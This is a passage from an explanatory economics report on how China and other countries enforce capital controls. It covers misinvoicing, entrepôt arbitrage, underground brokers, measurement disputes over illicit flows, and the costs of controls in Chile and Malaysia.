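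They then measured the effect using about 51,000 yearly observations of individual products in Chinese customs data. When the carry return rose by one standard deviation, re-imports of a product with an average value per kilo rose by 21.7% relative to those of a product worth $1 a kilo. A plain regression on the same data implies a rise of only about 3.5%. The larger figure comes from using the relative growth of the Chinese and American money supplies to predict the carry return, on the reasoning that traders cannot influence either. Liu, Tang and colleagues think the plain regression understates the effect, partly because costs such as diesel may rise when the trade is busy. The larger estimate is sound only if money growth affects re-imports of light, valuable goods through the carry return alone. Monthly records from Hong Kong's customs department show the same link, so the evidence that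 the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

The effect was stronger for products that state-owned firms re-imported, although one might expect government-controlled firms to follow government rules more closely than private firms do. Liu, Tang and colleagues had also considered the possibility that state firms benefit from better connections with customs.

### Trade that never touches the country

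China also opened a new channel for renminbi to cross the border in July 2009, when its central bank began letting selected firms use the currency to settle foreign trade. The aim was to encourage foreigners to use renminbi, and the central bank extended the permission to the whole country by August 2011. Firms settled almost none of China's foreign trade in renminbi in 2009, but by 2014 they settled almost a fifth of its goods trade that way.

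*Interest Arbitrage under Capital Controls* (Hu and Yuan, 2017) studied entrepôt trade, one form of trade used to disguise money flows, in which a firm buys goods abroad and resells them with little or no processing. Banks could settle these deals without customs papers, so there was less evidence that the goods existed than for ordinary imports. The paper uses central bank records of every renminbi payment reported as entrepôt trade in one rich coastal province from 2011 to 2016. Incoming and outgoing payments each totaled more than a trillion yuan.

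From mid-2012 to mid-2015, renminbi interest rates were usually higher in Shanghai than in Hong Kong, at times by three percentage points. A firm could profit by keeping a deposit on the mainland while in effect borrowing in Hong Kong through a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a foreign seller at a later date. The supposed seller turned the promise into cash at the Hong Kong interest rate, and the cash came back to the mainland as the proceeds of a resale. The mainland bank paid out a year later. The firm gained whenever the Shanghai rate exceeded the Hong Kong rate plus the bank's charge, typically an eighth of a point.

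The records fit this account closely. When the interest gap widened by one percentage point, renminbi inflows from entrepôt trade rose by about 21%. A year later, payments to settle letters of credit rose by roughly a third, and genuine resale would give little reason for this delayed increase. In August 2015 the central bank let the renminbi fall, and the currency became noticeably cheaper in Hong Kong than on the mainland. At the same time, payments out of the province by ordinary bank transfer, still reported as entrepôt trade, jumped. Entrepôt trade, which had been used to bring money in, was apparently now being used to take it out.

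Inflows responded less smoothly to the interest gap than the simple model predicts. When the gap peaked in early 2014, inflows were about 40 billion yuan a month, roughly three times their level in mid-2012, when the gap was close to zero. Hu and Yuan's estimate of 21% per percentage point would explain a rise of only about 75%. The rest may reflect the spread of renminbi settlement or firms learning how to use it. A wider gap also drew new firms into the trade, which suggests that each first had to cover a fixed cost in paperwork and start-up capital. If the model included this cost, small traders would stay out until the gap was wide enough, and then many would enter together.

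Hu and Yuan call the arbitrage "feasible but costly". If it had been cheap, traders would have moved money until the two interest rates were equal, but the gap lasted three years. The Hong Kong evidence as a whole supports this reading, since more money got through when the reward was higher and the controls still kept prices apart.

### Mirror statistics and their faults

Most estimates for whole countries rest on mirror statistics, which compare the exports one country reports with the imports its partner reports. Liu, Sheng and Wang also used them, but only to test whether the gap between the two reports moved with the spread. Other researchers treat the gap itself as the amount of misinvoicing, which is a much stronger claim.

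The best-known estimates come from Global Financial Integrity, a research and campaigning group in Washington. Importing countries generally include freight and insurance in the value of goods, and exporting countries leave them out, so the group usually starts by dividing the import figure by 1.1. If a country reports exports of $90 million to a partner that reports receiving $110 million, the adjusted import figure is $100 million. The group counts the remaining $10 million as understated exports, or money that stayed abroad.

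If freight and insurance added 5%, the gap would be $14.8 million, and if they added 15%, it would be $5.7 million. Raymond Baker, the group's founder, answered in *Magnitudes versus Methodologies?* (2016) that using 5% or 15% made no material difference to the group's totals. Errors may average out over the 150 countries it covers, but an official looking at one trading partner cannot assume they do.

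Goods in transit cause larger errors. Nitsch describes a $1 million container that a developing country ships to Antwerp, for sale somewhere in the European Union. The exporting country records a sale to Belgium. If the goods go straight on to Germany, Belgium records nothing and Germany records an import from the developing country. Exports to Belgium then look overstated by $1 million, and exports to Germany look understated by the same amount. The errors cancel when the countries are added together, but a researcher who checks each country separately and counts only the apparent outflows will wrongly record $1 million of illicit money.

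Timing can have a similar effect, as when a ship leaves in December and docks in January. If the two customs services file the same goods under different product codes, a comparison by product will show two gaps, even if no trader is cheating. Byron McKinney and Edward Stoltenberg, who wrote a paper on price checks for a trade finance association, told Global Trade Review that product codes often fail to match because there are so many categories to choose from (*Trade misinvoicing “pervasive and rising” across Asia*).

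Other faults make the trade gap understate the fraud. When buyer and seller agree on the same false price, both countries record it and no gap appears. Baker acknowledges this and adds that the figures leave out services, which are easy to misprice. The goods in the trucks example would not show up either, since both sides could report them truthfully. The fraud could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap.

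Estimates of trade misinvoicing can depend heavily on how they treat goods in transit, as Hong Kong shows. *Illicit Financial Flows from China and the Role of Trade Misinvoicing* (2012), by Global Financial Integrity, estimated that China had lost $3.79 trillion from 2000 to 2011. Chinese goods that reach America through Hong Kong can appear in the mainland's records as exports to Hong Kong and in American records as imports from China, which is the Antwerp problem on a large scale. In 2013 the group changed its method, including its treatment of this trade. According to Nitsch, its estimate of Chinese misinvoicing in 2009 fell from $295 billion to $99 billion. The group now advises readers to cite a later report for China.

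The same overhaul also switched some countries from comparisons with the whole world to comparisons with each trading partner. Russia's figure for 2009 rose from $7 billion to $123 billion, and India's from nothing to $29 billion. Baker points out that the correction for Hong Kong did not materially change the worldwide total, but Nitsch's table suggests that this was because large increases elsewhere offset the fall for China. In an earlier paper, *Trillion Dollar Estimate*, Nitsch argued that the group's results had "no substantive meaning", citing arbitrary assumptions, mixed methods and skewed samples.

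### A gap of $1.7 trillion

In March 2026 the group published *Trade-related Illicit Financial Flows in Developing Asia*, which covers 2013 to 2022. It puts the region's trade gap at $824 billion in 2013 and about $1.69 trillion in 2022. China's gap averaged 24.9% of its trade and totaled $6.96 trillion over the decade. The introduction says these figures indicate exposure to misinvoicing, not proven illicit proceeds. Later chapters are less careful, calling the gaps "illicit outflows" and saying that trillions of dollars have been "smuggled out, laundered, or lost to governments".

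The introduction, which is the better guide, gives a regional average gap of 20.3% of trade, with the ten highest country ratios all between 21% and 26%. Those ten include China, which has strict capital controls, the Maldives, which imports most of its goods, and Samoa. These countries differ greatly in their taxes, their controls and what they trade, so if misinvoicing produced most of the gap, their ratios would probably vary more. A shared measurement error would explain the similarity more easily, although according to the report, ratios this high are in many cases a sign of deliberate mispricing.

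In December 2015 a wide spread created a strong motive for fake trade with Hong Kong, but Liu, Sheng and Wang attributed only 27% of that month's trade gap to it. Taxes, other frauds and statistical noise must explain the remaining three-quarters or so. Treating the whole gap as capital flight would have produced an estimate nearly four times too high. The money was also making a round trip, so even the $7.2 billion was not a loss to China in the 2026 report's sense of the word.

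Baker's broader defence is that precision matters little, because policy against illicit flows would be the same whether the true worldwide outflow were $500 billion, $1 trillion or $1.5 trillion. That may be true for deciding whether to prosecute fraud, but a government deciding whether to keep a capital control needs to know how much money evades the control and in which direction, and a threefold range is too wide for that.

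Trade gaps are more useful for comparisons than for estimating totals. *Determinants of Trade Misinvoicing*, a study of 35 countries over 26 years, relates misinvoicing to interest-rate differences, corruption, political stability and the openness of the capital account. According to a summary in The Leap Journal (2012), a blog on the Indian economy, export misinvoicing rose by 0.8% to 1.3% of exports for each 0.1 increase on an index of legal capital controls. The summary also puts the capital moved by misinvoicing in developing countries at 7.6% of GDP on average. The first result deserves more trust than the second because freight and transit errors inflate estimates of misinvoicing everywhere, but they would create a false link with capital controls only if they were worse where controls were tighter.

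The Tax Justice Network's *Trade estimates*, a review of the research, does not recommend mirror statistics for estimating the scale of illicit flows but suggests they may help select cases for audit. It also reports that the IMF objected when officials considered using such data for a United Nations target on illicit flows. The IMF's representative argued that estimates should rest on customs reports and knowledge of each country. Measures based on price gaps between markets or on the balance of payments also have weaknesses.

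Global Financial Integrity recommends that Asian customs services share their records as goods move, so that one country can check an import against its partner's export entry. This would bring back part of Keynes's idea of control at both ends, applied to goods instead of bank accounts. It would catch a trader who declares one price at export and another at import, but not two firms that agree on a false price. Catching those firms requires someone to judge what the goods are worth. Banks that finance trade already try to do this, but McKinney and Stoltenberg told Global Trade Review that it is hard because an invoice may combine the price of the goods with freight and insurance, and bulk buyers often get discounts. An unusual price may therefore be honest.

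## How does China limit flows, and how much gets through?

A mainland Chinese resident who wants to exchange yuan for foreign currency has to use an authorised bank, which must confirm that the rules allow the purpose. The State Administration of Foreign Exchange (SAFE), an agency under the central bank, writes most of those rules, monitors the payments and manages China's foreign currency reserves, the largest in the world.

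China accepted the IMF's obligations on current payments in December 1996, so an importer with genuine documents can buy as many dollars as the invoice requires. Rules on capital flows are tighter, and they differ for individuals, companies and investment funds.

### Who may send how much

Each person may buy up to $50,000 in foreign currency a year with little more than an identity card and a stated purpose. A student's family can buy more by showing the bank a university's fee notice, because tuition is a current payment. The allowance can't be used to buy assets such as a flat in Sydney, or even to put down a deposit of a few thousand dollars on one. The bank can check the purpose written on the form, but it can't check how the buyer uses the money afterwards.

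China's reserves stood at $3.4163 trillion at the end of June, according to SAFE's *Foreign Exchange Receipts and Payments Data for the First Half of 2026* (2026), the transcript of a press conference. About 68 million people, one resident in twenty, could buy all of that without exceeding their $50,000 allowances. China can offer everyone this allowance only because most people want far less in most years, just as a bank can promise every depositor cash on demand because few withdraw everything at once.

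A company that wants to buy a foreign business generally needs clearance from the planning and commerce authorities. It then registers the deal, and its bank releases the money. SAFE once handled registration itself but has been delegating it to banks and plans to delegate more. Officials said at the same press conference that earlier reforms had cut some procedures from three working days to one and halved the documents companies submit.

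Households can buy foreign shares through funds. Under the Qualified Domestic Institutional Investor (QDII) programme, which began in 2006, SAFE gives selected institutions a quota for foreign securities. A fund manager with a quota of $500 million can buy that much abroad and sell units in the fund to savers for yuan. The savers gain or lose with foreign markets, but they get their money back in yuan on the mainland. Since 2014, a separate scheme has let mainland investors buy shares in Hong Kong through their own brokers, and their proceeds also return to the mainland when they sell.

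SAFE issues new quota at some times and withholds it at others. It issued no new QDII quota between spring 2015 and spring 2018, when it was worried about outflows, and in July 2026 it was preparing a new round. If savers want more foreign shares than the quotas allow, the price of existing fund units rises. In January 2024, buyers in Shanghai paid over 10% more for a fund tracking Japanese shares than the shares were worth. British investors paid the same kind of premium in the investment currency market.

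### Why one currency has two markets

China wanted foreigners to use the renminbi for trade, but foreigners are reluctant to hold a currency they cannot freely sell. Opening the mainland market would have solved this but ended the capital controls, so the government let a pool of renminbi build up in Hong Kong, where anyone could trade it, and kept the mainland's banks and markets behind the existing controls.

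On the mainland, China's central bank announces a reference rate each morning and lets the price of the dollar move up to 2% above or below it. Hong Kong has no such limit. Renminbi can move between the two markets to settle trade and through approved investment schemes. If it could move for any purpose, traders would buy it wherever it was cheaper until the prices were equal. The controls therefore allow a price difference to persist, and researchers use that difference to gauge how strong the controls are.

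### Value that moves when money does not

People who want to send more than the rules permit can use informal value transfer, in which a broker offsets payments in two places. The Chinese press calls these brokers underground banks. Suppose the official price of a dollar is 7 yuan. A client in Shenzhen pays a broker 7.2 million yuan, and the broker's partner in Hong Kong pays $1 million into the client's account there. The client has paid 200,000 yuan more than the official price for dollars that no bank would have sold him. No money has crossed the border, but the broker now owes his partner $1 million.

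The brokers can settle the debt with a customer who wants to exchange dollars for yuan. A mainland exporter is owed $1 million by a foreign buyer and needs yuan to pay her workers. If she brings the dollars home, her bank will give her 7 million yuan. The broker offers 7.1 million, so she has the buyer pay the partner in Hong Kong and collects her yuan in Shenzhen. The two brokers are now even and share 100,000 yuan, and again no money has crossed the border.

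China's reserves still end up smaller. The exporter would have sold her dollars to a mainland bank, and they could have reached the central bank through the banking system. Instead the client has them, so the official market has $1 million less, just as if he had bought the dollars from his own bank.

Brokers need enough exporters selling dollars to match the clients buying them. If clients want to take out $10 million but exporters offer only $4 million, the brokers must settle the other $6 million some other way, such as with cash, false invoices or crypto-assets. They can also raise the price. At 7.5 yuan to the dollar, some clients will give up and more exporters will sell to brokers instead of banks. The brokers' price therefore rises most when many people want to move money out at once, and each rise draws more dollars away from the official market.

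Some people avoid brokers by pooling allowances. A family moving $1 million needs the $50,000 allowances of twenty people. SAFE prohibits this and can suspend the allowance of anyone who lends it for the rest of that year and the next two. At a premium of 0.2 yuan on the dollar, an allowance is worth up to 10,000 yuan to someone who needs it. People who never go abroad have no use for their own allowances, so the penalty deters least those with the most to lend.

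### The test of 2015 to 2017

Money mostly flowed into China for a decade, and its reserves reached $3.99 trillion by June 2014. Growth then slowed, the central bank began to cut interest rates, and the reserves fell to $3.65 trillion by July 2015. On 11 August the central bank set the renminbi's reference rate against the dollar nearly 2% lower, and presented this as a step towards a market-based exchange rate. The renminbi lost about 3% against the dollar in three days.

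Holders of yuan expected further devaluation. Companies that had borrowed dollars hurried to repay them, exporters held on to foreign earnings, and households used their allowances. The yuan did fall further. A dollar cost 6.21 yuan just before the devaluation and about 6.95 at the end of 2016, so someone who bought dollars at the earlier rate and held them gained almost 12% in yuan, before interest.

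The central bank slowed the yuan's fall by selling dollars. According to SAFE, reserves fell by $94 billion in August 2015 and by $108 billion in December. In January 2017 they dipped below $3 trillion, a quarter below their peak. Changes in the euro and in bond prices also affect the value of reserves, but they explain little of the loss. The balance of payments, which excludes such changes, records a fall in reserves of about $340 billion in 2015 and $440 billion in 2016.

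Under the trilemma, a government in this position must raise interest rates, let the currency fall or restrict capital. China let its currency fall slowly and tightened its restrictions. From October 2015, a bank that sold customers dollars for future delivery had to leave 20% of the contract's value at the central bank for a year, without interest. For a bank that pays 3% for its funds, this costs 0.6% of the contract's value, so the rule worked as a tax. Other measures limited flows directly. SAFE capped the cash a cardholder could withdraw abroad at 100,000 yuan a year. From late 2016, officials vetted company transfers that they would previously have approved with little scrutiny, and they blocked or delayed many purchases of foreign property, hotels and sports clubs.

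The $50,000 allowance stayed the same, but from January 2017 people who used it had to describe the purpose in more detail and promise not to buy property, securities or investment-type insurance abroad. Lying on the form could now bring a penalty.

Banks also had to report more. ChinaFile's *China to Boost Checks on Overseas Spending* (2017), an article from the Chinese magazine *Caixin*, describes a rule that from 1 September 2017 required banks to tell SAFE each day about every cash withdrawal abroad on a mainland card and every foreign card payment above 1,000 yuan, then about $147. SAFE said the rule was meant to catch money laundering, terrorist financing and tax evasion and did not change its foreign exchange policy. But the rule gave officials a record of small payments that they could add up by person.

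Recorded outflows reversed in 2017. The financial account, excluding reserves, showed a net inflow of more than $100 billion, after net outflows of more than $400 billion in both 2015 and 2016. China's non-financial companies invested 29% less abroad than in 2016. Reserves recovered to $3.14 trillion by the end of the year, and the central bank cut the 20% deposit requirement to zero in September.

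A weaker dollar also helped reduce outflows in 2017. The dollar fell against most currencies that year, and the renminbi rose to about 6.5 to the dollar. Anyone who bought dollars in January had lost money by December, so the motive to move money out of China weakened as the rules tightened. The fall in companies' foreign investment is better evidence that the controls worked, since it was steepest in the industries that officials had singled out.

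### Measuring leakage by price

One way to tell whether a capital control works is to compare returns on its two sides after removing exchange-rate risk. Suppose a dollar costs 6.5 yuan today, and a Hong Kong bank will agree now to sell dollars in a year at 6.6 yuan each. Yuan deposits on the mainland pay 4% and dollar deposits pay 1%. A saver who could move money freely across the border could change $100 into 650 yuan, earn interest to reach 676 yuan, and convert that into $102.42 at the agreed price. Keeping the money in dollars would give her $101. The difference, about 1.4 percentage points, is the covered interest gap, which she could earn without risk.

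In an open market, banks would borrow dollars, buy yuan and keep the difference until the gap closed. A persistent gap means that something is stopping them. If a false invoice costs 1% of the money moved, traders will start using one when the gap passes 1%, which will push it back towards that figure. The gap therefore roughly equals the lowest cost of getting money past the controls, but it does not measure how much money has been moved.

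*China's Capital Flight* (Cheung, Steinkamp and Westermann, 2015) cites earlier work by Guonan Ma and Robert McCauley (2008) and by Cheung and Risto Herrala (2014) as evidence that China's controls are porous. The three-year gap in renminbi interest rates that Hu and Yuan studied shows that porous controls can still bind.

A government can also directly change the price gap used to measure pressure on its controls. In January 2016, when the renminbi was much cheaper in Hong Kong than on the mainland, Chinese state banks bought it there, by most accounts on the central bank's instructions. Renminbi became so scarce that Hong Kong banks charged each other an annual rate of 67% to borrow it overnight. Traders who had borrowed the currency to bet against it had to buy it back, and the gap closed within days. People still wanted to move money out of China, and the country's reserves kept falling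 for another year.

### Measuring leakage by what is missing

The other gauge comes from the balance of payments, the official record of a country's transactions with the rest of the world. Statisticians enter each transaction twice. When an exporter sells goods for $1 million, they record both the goods and the $1 million she received. If they find the goods but not the money, they add a line called net errors and omissions to balance the books. A negative figure suggests that money left the country unrecorded.

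In the example of the two brokers, customs recorded the exporter's goods, but her dollars went into the client's account in Hong Kong, which he probably didn't report. Errors and omissions would show minus $1 million. If the dollars had instead come from a relative abroad sending money to support a family, neither half would be recorded, and the line would show nothing. Pooled allowances may not appear there either, because banks record them as travel or family support. A false invoice doesn't appear if the statisticians accept it as trade. The line therefore leaves out much of the leakage, and it also includes honest mistakes.

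Researchers have tried to produce better estimates, with inconsistent results. *Capital Flight from China* (Gunter, 2013), a draft by an economist at Lehigh University, applies two standard methods to the same years. The balance of payments method adds the unexplained outflow to the short-term money that non-bank companies and individuals openly sent abroad. In 2010, the unexplained outflow was $59.8 billion and the short-term money was $68.6 billion, for a total of $128.4 billion.

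The residual method estimates capital flight by comparing the money a country obtained with the uses it reported. In 2010 China had a current account surplus of $305.4 billion, received $124.9 billion of net direct investment and increased its foreign debt by $115.2 billion. Of that $545.5 billion total, $471.7 billion went into reserves, and the method counts the remaining $73.8 billion as capital flight.

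Defensible methods give very different estimates from the same accounts. The balance of payments and residual methods agree on the direction of the flow for 2010, but for 2009 the first gives an outflow of $112 billion and the second an inflow of $6 billion. When Gunter corrects the residual figure for 2010, mainly by adding apparent trade misinvoicing, it rises to between $146 billion and $256 billion, depending on which trading partners he includes. He also cites a People's Bank of China estimate that $60–80 billion a year moved unreported between 2008 and 2011.

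Cheung and colleagues compared the residual method with a measure of trade misinvoicing, using quarterly data from 1998 to mid-2014. The two would rise and fall together if they measured the same flows, but their correlation was −0.04, which is not statistically different from zero. On average, the misinvoicing measure showed an outflow of 0.72% of GDP and the residual showed 0.12%. After about 2009, the misinvoicing measure showed money apparently coming in through trade, while the residual showed it leaving.

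Both may be right. Hu and Yuan found that trading firms brought money in during those years to earn the higher mainland interest rate, and a wealthy family might have been moving savings to Vancouver at the same time. Cheung and colleagues suggest that different parts of the population use the two routes. In their statistical tests, economic growth, inflation, the exchange-rate regime and capital control policy all helped to explain the misinvoicing measure, but none explained the residual.

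Cheung and colleagues also tested whether the price gauge predicts the flows. When the covered return on yuan rose, measured capital flight fell, as theory predicts. This held for every measure and was statistically significant in all of the simplest tests. The relationship lost significance once they added variables for Chinese policy, and it weakened after 2007, particularly for misinvoicing. They link the change after 2007 to US monetary policy following the financial crisis, a more variable exchange rate, tighter controls and trade friction.

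In 2017, the onshore and offshore prices of the renminbi had drawn close together, which suggests that the pressure to move money out of China had gone or that moving it cost little. But errors and omissions in the balance of payments still showed roughly $200 billion leaving that year, as they had in 2015 and 2016. Tighter controls had reversed the recorded flows but left the unexplained ones almost unchanged.

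One possible explanation is that the people behind the unexplained outflow had motives other than profiting from a spread. Gunter recounts the economist Rüdiger Dornbusch's distinction between flight from a sudden danger, such as devaluation, and a slow outflow from savers who want to avoid tax or cannot diversify their investments at home. Savers in the second group will keep moving money even in a calm year. Gunter argues that capital flight grew while China's economy was booming and its currency rising, and he attributes this to the high cost of using China's own financial markets, not to the controls. Part of the $200 billion may also reflect poor statistics, for instance on what Chinese tourists spent abroad.

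### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Since then the unexplained item has shrunk and at times changed sign. In 2025 China had a current account surplus of $735.0 billion and a deficit of $773.5 billion on the capital and financial account, including reserves (SAFE, 2026). The deficit exceeded the surplus by $38.5 billion, which was recorded under errors and omissions as an unexplained inflow. That is less than 1% of China's trade in goods.

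Annual totals hide large quarterly swings in unexplained flows. CEIC, a data company, lists an inflow of $41.8 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and SAFE's figures show an outflow of $9.0 billion for the fourth. SAFE (2026) reported an inflow of $3.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. The second quarter had an outflow of about $37 billion, calculated using the nine-month totals in etnet's *《中國監管》外匯局：三季度中國經常帳戶順差2761億美元* (2026), which show a current account surplus of $654.1 billion and a capital and financial account deficit of $621.3 billion. The $32.8 billion difference comes entirely from the first half of the year, because SAFE's preliminary third-quarter figures include errors and omissions in the financial account and so balance automatically.

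These figures are hard to compare with those of 2015–17 because SAFE has since changed how it measures trade. Since 2022 it has relied mainly on companies' reports of when goods change owners instead of customs records of when they cross the border, and in 2025 it changed its sources for transport services. A better count of trade shrinks errors and omissions even if evasion does not fall. Neither method would reveal leakage that officials record as trade or travel.

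Excluding reserves, China's financial account recorded an outflow of $820.1 billion in 2025, about twice the figure for the crisis year of 2016, but there was no run on the currency. The outflow grew mainly because the current account surplus had grown from only about $200 billion in 2016. Li Bin, SAFE's deputy head, told the July 2026 press conference that a larger surplus necessarily comes with a larger financial deficit, and that this does not mean pressure for outflows has grown.

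The two accounts have to match whether people invest abroad willingly or flee, so his arithmetic cannot show which they are doing. Other figures support him better. In the first half of 2026, individuals and non-bank companies received $247.2 billion more from abroad than they sent, and banks bought $271.2 billion more foreign currency from customers than they sold to them. If people were fleeing the currency, customers would have bought more foreign currency than they sold.

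Most of the outflow also went through institutions that officials can supervise. Chinese residents bought $360.6 billion of foreign shares and bonds in 2025, and by mid-2026 they held $2.16 trillion, not counting official reserves. etnet's *【聚焦人幣】外匯局：10月中國外匯市場總計成交3.77萬億美元* (2026) reports that banks and other financial institutions held 85% of this total, and that 43% of the total was in Hong Kong.

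Companies also respond to interest rates through legal channels. In September 2026, mainland firms lent more to their affiliates abroad. etnet's *【聚焦人幣】外匯局：9月銀行結售匯順差為562億美元，環比增長15.9%* (2026) reports that SAFE's spokesman linked the increase to changes in interest rates inside and outside China, and said the renminbi was becoming a currency to borrow in. A decade earlier, trading firms had used fake resales to exploit differences between Chinese and foreign rates.

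China tightened the rules for individuals in the same year. In May 2026 the securities regulator, the central bank, the police ministry and five other bodies announced a plan to shut down unlicensed offshore services that sold investments to mainlanders, and regulators soon took action against the online brokers Futu, Up Fintech and Long Bridge. IANS's *China's tighter cross‑border fund flow rules may accelerate household capital exodus* (2026) dates the campaign to 22 May and describes pressure on brokers in Hong Kong and Singapore to wind down their cross-border business. The prediction in its title deserves little weight because it comes from an opinionated report in a Ugandan newspaper.

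In August officials circulated draft rules that would regulate individuals' investments abroad, from property to the purchase of whole companies, in the same way as companies' investments. China Economic Review's *China targets individual offshore investment loopholes* (2026) quotes a lawyer who expects the main channels for individuals' portfolio investment to stay open while grey-market ones shrink. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), a legal commentary, mentions two further measures, an order on outbound investment and a tax announcement on offshore trusts.

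Rules on trade payments, by contrast, are loosening. Xinhua's *China to expand institutional opening-up of forex in H2* (2026) reports that SAFE will extend simpler procedures for trade payments to the whole country. In the earlier model of disguised trade, firms disguise more capital flows as trade when paperwork gets simpler and when trade grows. Officials are accepting some of that risk to make honest trade cheaper, while closing routes that serve mainly to move savings.

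### Do controls that leak this much still bind?

A capital control can limit flows even if some money gets through, and the most direct sign that it does is a price gap between its two sides. Mainland and Hong Kong interest rates stayed apart for years before August 2015. More recently, mainland savers have paid well over the value of foreign shares to buy them through a fund with a quota. Neither would happen if everyone could move money across the border cheaply.

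The size of the leak in the worst years supports the same answer. At the end of 2016 China's money supply, counted as cash and most bank deposits, was about 155 trillion yuan, or $22 trillion. Reserves of $3 trillion would have covered less than a seventh of that, and the unexplained outflow of some $200 billion a year was about 1% of it. If people had been free to exchange their money while they expected the renminbi to fall, a far larger share could have left. Nobody knows how much, because many savers would have kept their money in China from habit or because their homes and jobs were there.

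The controls slowed the outflow enough for the central bank to outlast it, but they did not save the reserves by themselves. The central bank spent almost $800 billion over two years before the reserves steadied, which few other governments could have afforded, and a weaker dollar also helped. Officials had to keep adding rules, which suggests that the existing ones were too weak for the pressure.

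China's controls also restrict some people much more than others. A company that trades through Hong Kong can often move money legally or nearly legally at a cost of about 1%, and a household with a few thousand dollars of foreign spending never reaches its limit. The controls most restrict people with large savings and no foreign business, who must pay a broker, use their relatives' allowances or wait for SAFE to issue more quota.

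## What does enforcement cost, and who pays?

A government's accounts include only the administrative cost of a capital control, and only part of that. Britain's figure of £13 million a year left out what commercial banks spent on checking payments, which they presumably recovered from their customers.

Capital controls have three other costs. They delay honest traders and burden them with paperwork, make borrowing more expensive for firms without good connections, and let officials grant exceptions that people will pay for. These costs fall mainly on people outside the government, so economists have to estimate them.

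### Paperwork as a tariff

Officials who suspect that a few invoices in a hundred are false do not know which ones, so they ask everyone for more documents. Shang-Jin Wei and Zhiwei Zhang argued in *Collateral Damage* (2007) that governments trying to stop evasion inspect more goods at the border and demand more paperwork, which makes all trade more expensive.

Suppose a bank takes an extra 30 days to verify a payment for $100,000 of machine parts. At 12% a year, the importer pays $1,000 to finance the wait, and preparing the documents costs another $500. These costs add 1.5% to the price. A shopkeeper importing $3,000 of goods pays only $30 for the wait but the same $500 for the documents, which adds nearly 18%, so she may stop importing. Large companies can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of shipments.

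Wei and Zhang measured controls using the IMF's annual survey of its members' exchange rules. The survey lists many separate restrictions, so they could grade countries by the extent of their controls instead of sorting them into open and closed. They then estimated how much less countries traded when their controls were stricter, after allowing for the usual influences on trade, such as the size of the two economies and the distance between them.

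"Collateral Damage: Exchange Controls and International Trade" found that tightening controls on trade payments by one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average country to a distinctly strict one, reduced trade as much as raising tariffs by about 14 percentage points. For controls on foreign exchange transactions, the equivalent was about 11 points. A 14% tariff on a $1 million machine would raise $140,000 for the treasury, whereas nobody receives the value lost when controls cause a month's delay.

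These figures depend on estimates of how much controls and tariffs each affect trade. If the estimated effect of tariffs is too low, the tariff equivalent comes out too high. Governments also tend to tighten controls when they are short of foreign currency, when their countries would import less anyway. The larger figure is for controls on trade payments, which the IMF's rules discourage. A government that restricts only capital and checks trade lightly should do less harm, but it will catch fewer false invoices.

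### Dearer loans for smaller firms

From 1991 to 1998 Chile discouraged short-term foreign money with the *encaje*, which required many borrowers to deposit part of any foreign loan at the central bank without interest. For most of that time the share was 30%, and the deposit lasted a year regardless of the loan's length.

A firm that borrowed $100,000 at 6% under this rule could use only $70,000 at first and lost $1,800 of interest on the rest. This raised the annual cost of the money it could use by about 2.6 percentage points on a one-year loan, ten points on a three-month loan, and 0.2 points on a ten-year loan. Like any one-off levy, the rule fell hardest on short loans, as its designers intended. But usually only large, well-known companies can sell ten-year bonds to foreigners. A smaller company may be able to borrow only for short periods, or only from a local bank, which can charge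 more when foreign money is expensive.

Forbes (2007), in *One cost of the Chilean capital controls*, tested whether this happened to companies listed on the Chilean stock market. She reasoned that a firm able to borrow freely will invest whenever a project looks profitable, while one that cannot has to wait until it has the cash. If a firm's investment closely follows its cash in hand, it is probably short of credit. While the *encaje* was in force, she found this pattern among the smaller listed firms, and it weakened as firms got larger. She did not find it before or after.

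The before-and-after comparison makes it less likely that small Chilean firms were always short of credit, but it does not rule out other causes that began and ended in the same years. Her sample also leaves out thousands of unlisted companies, which had even fewer ways to raise money. The controls may have cost these companies more, though some never borrowed abroad, directly or indirectly, and may not have been affected.

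The harm depended on more than firm size. Andreasen, Bauducco and Dardati (2024), in *Capital controls and firm performance*, conclude that exporters in industries that need a lot of machinery and buildings suffered most, partly because of higher financing costs. This is a problem for a government relying on exports for recovery. In the model from a working paper of the same name, however, total exports can still rise, because scarcer credit reduces production, investment and sales at home, and firms look for customers abroad.

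### Friends of the prime minister

Malaysia announced capital controls on 1 September 1998, during the Asian financial crisis. It closed the offshore market in its currency, the ringgit, and barred foreigners for a year from taking their investments home. The next day it fixed the ringgit at 3.80 to the dollar. Hours later the prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, dismissed Anwar Ibrahim, his deputy and finance minister, who had cut government spending and promised not to use capital controls. Police jailed Anwar later that month.

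Controls like these can make it easier for a government to help its friends. Without them, investors who dislike a bailout sell their shares and move the money abroad, and the currency falls. When investors cannot take their money out, the government has less to fear from them. In November 1997, before Malaysia imposed its controls, the authorities waived stock market rules so that a subsidiary of Renong, an indebted conglomerate with a well-connected chairman, could rescue its parent, and share prices fell sharply.

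*Cronyism and capital controls* (Johnson and Mitton, 2002) looked for this effect in the share prices of 424 Malaysian companies. It used a book written before the crisis by the economists Edmund Terence Gomez and Jomo K. S. to identify companies whose managers or large shareholders were close to leading politicians. Many of these ties went back to school friendships or early business dealings, so a company's line of business probably did not determine which politician it was connected to.

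From July 1997 to August 1998, the shares of politically connected companies fell about 7.7 percentage points more than those of unconnected companies of similar size, debt and industry. In September 1998, companies tied to Mahathir or his allies returned 19.9 percentage points more than comparable unconnected ones, while those tied mainly to Anwar returned 6.3 points less. The companies tied to Mahathir or his allies gained an estimated $5 billion in market value that month, and Johnson and Mitton attributed about 32% of the gain, or $1.6 billion, to political connections.

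They tested several innocent explanations. Connected companies had more debt and so stood to gain more from lower interest rates, but the result already allows for debt. Nor did these companies' shares rise faster in every market recovery, since they did not do so in February 1998, November 1998 or April 1999, when the market also rose strongly. Official preferences for companies owned by ethnic Malays did not explain the difference either.

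Anwar's dismissal is harder to set aside, because it would have helped Mahathir's companies and hurt Anwar's even if Malaysia had left its borders open. Comparing the two groups therefore shows that connections had value, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the controls. To do that, Johnson and Mitton tested whether Mahathir's companies gained more if they had no access to foreign capital, and so had nothing to lose from the controls. Among banks and other financial companies, those without access gained 54.2 points and those with access gained 22.1. Among all other companies, the gains were nearly the same, at 13.5 and 12.2 points. Johnson and Mitton describe this evidence as "not especially strong".

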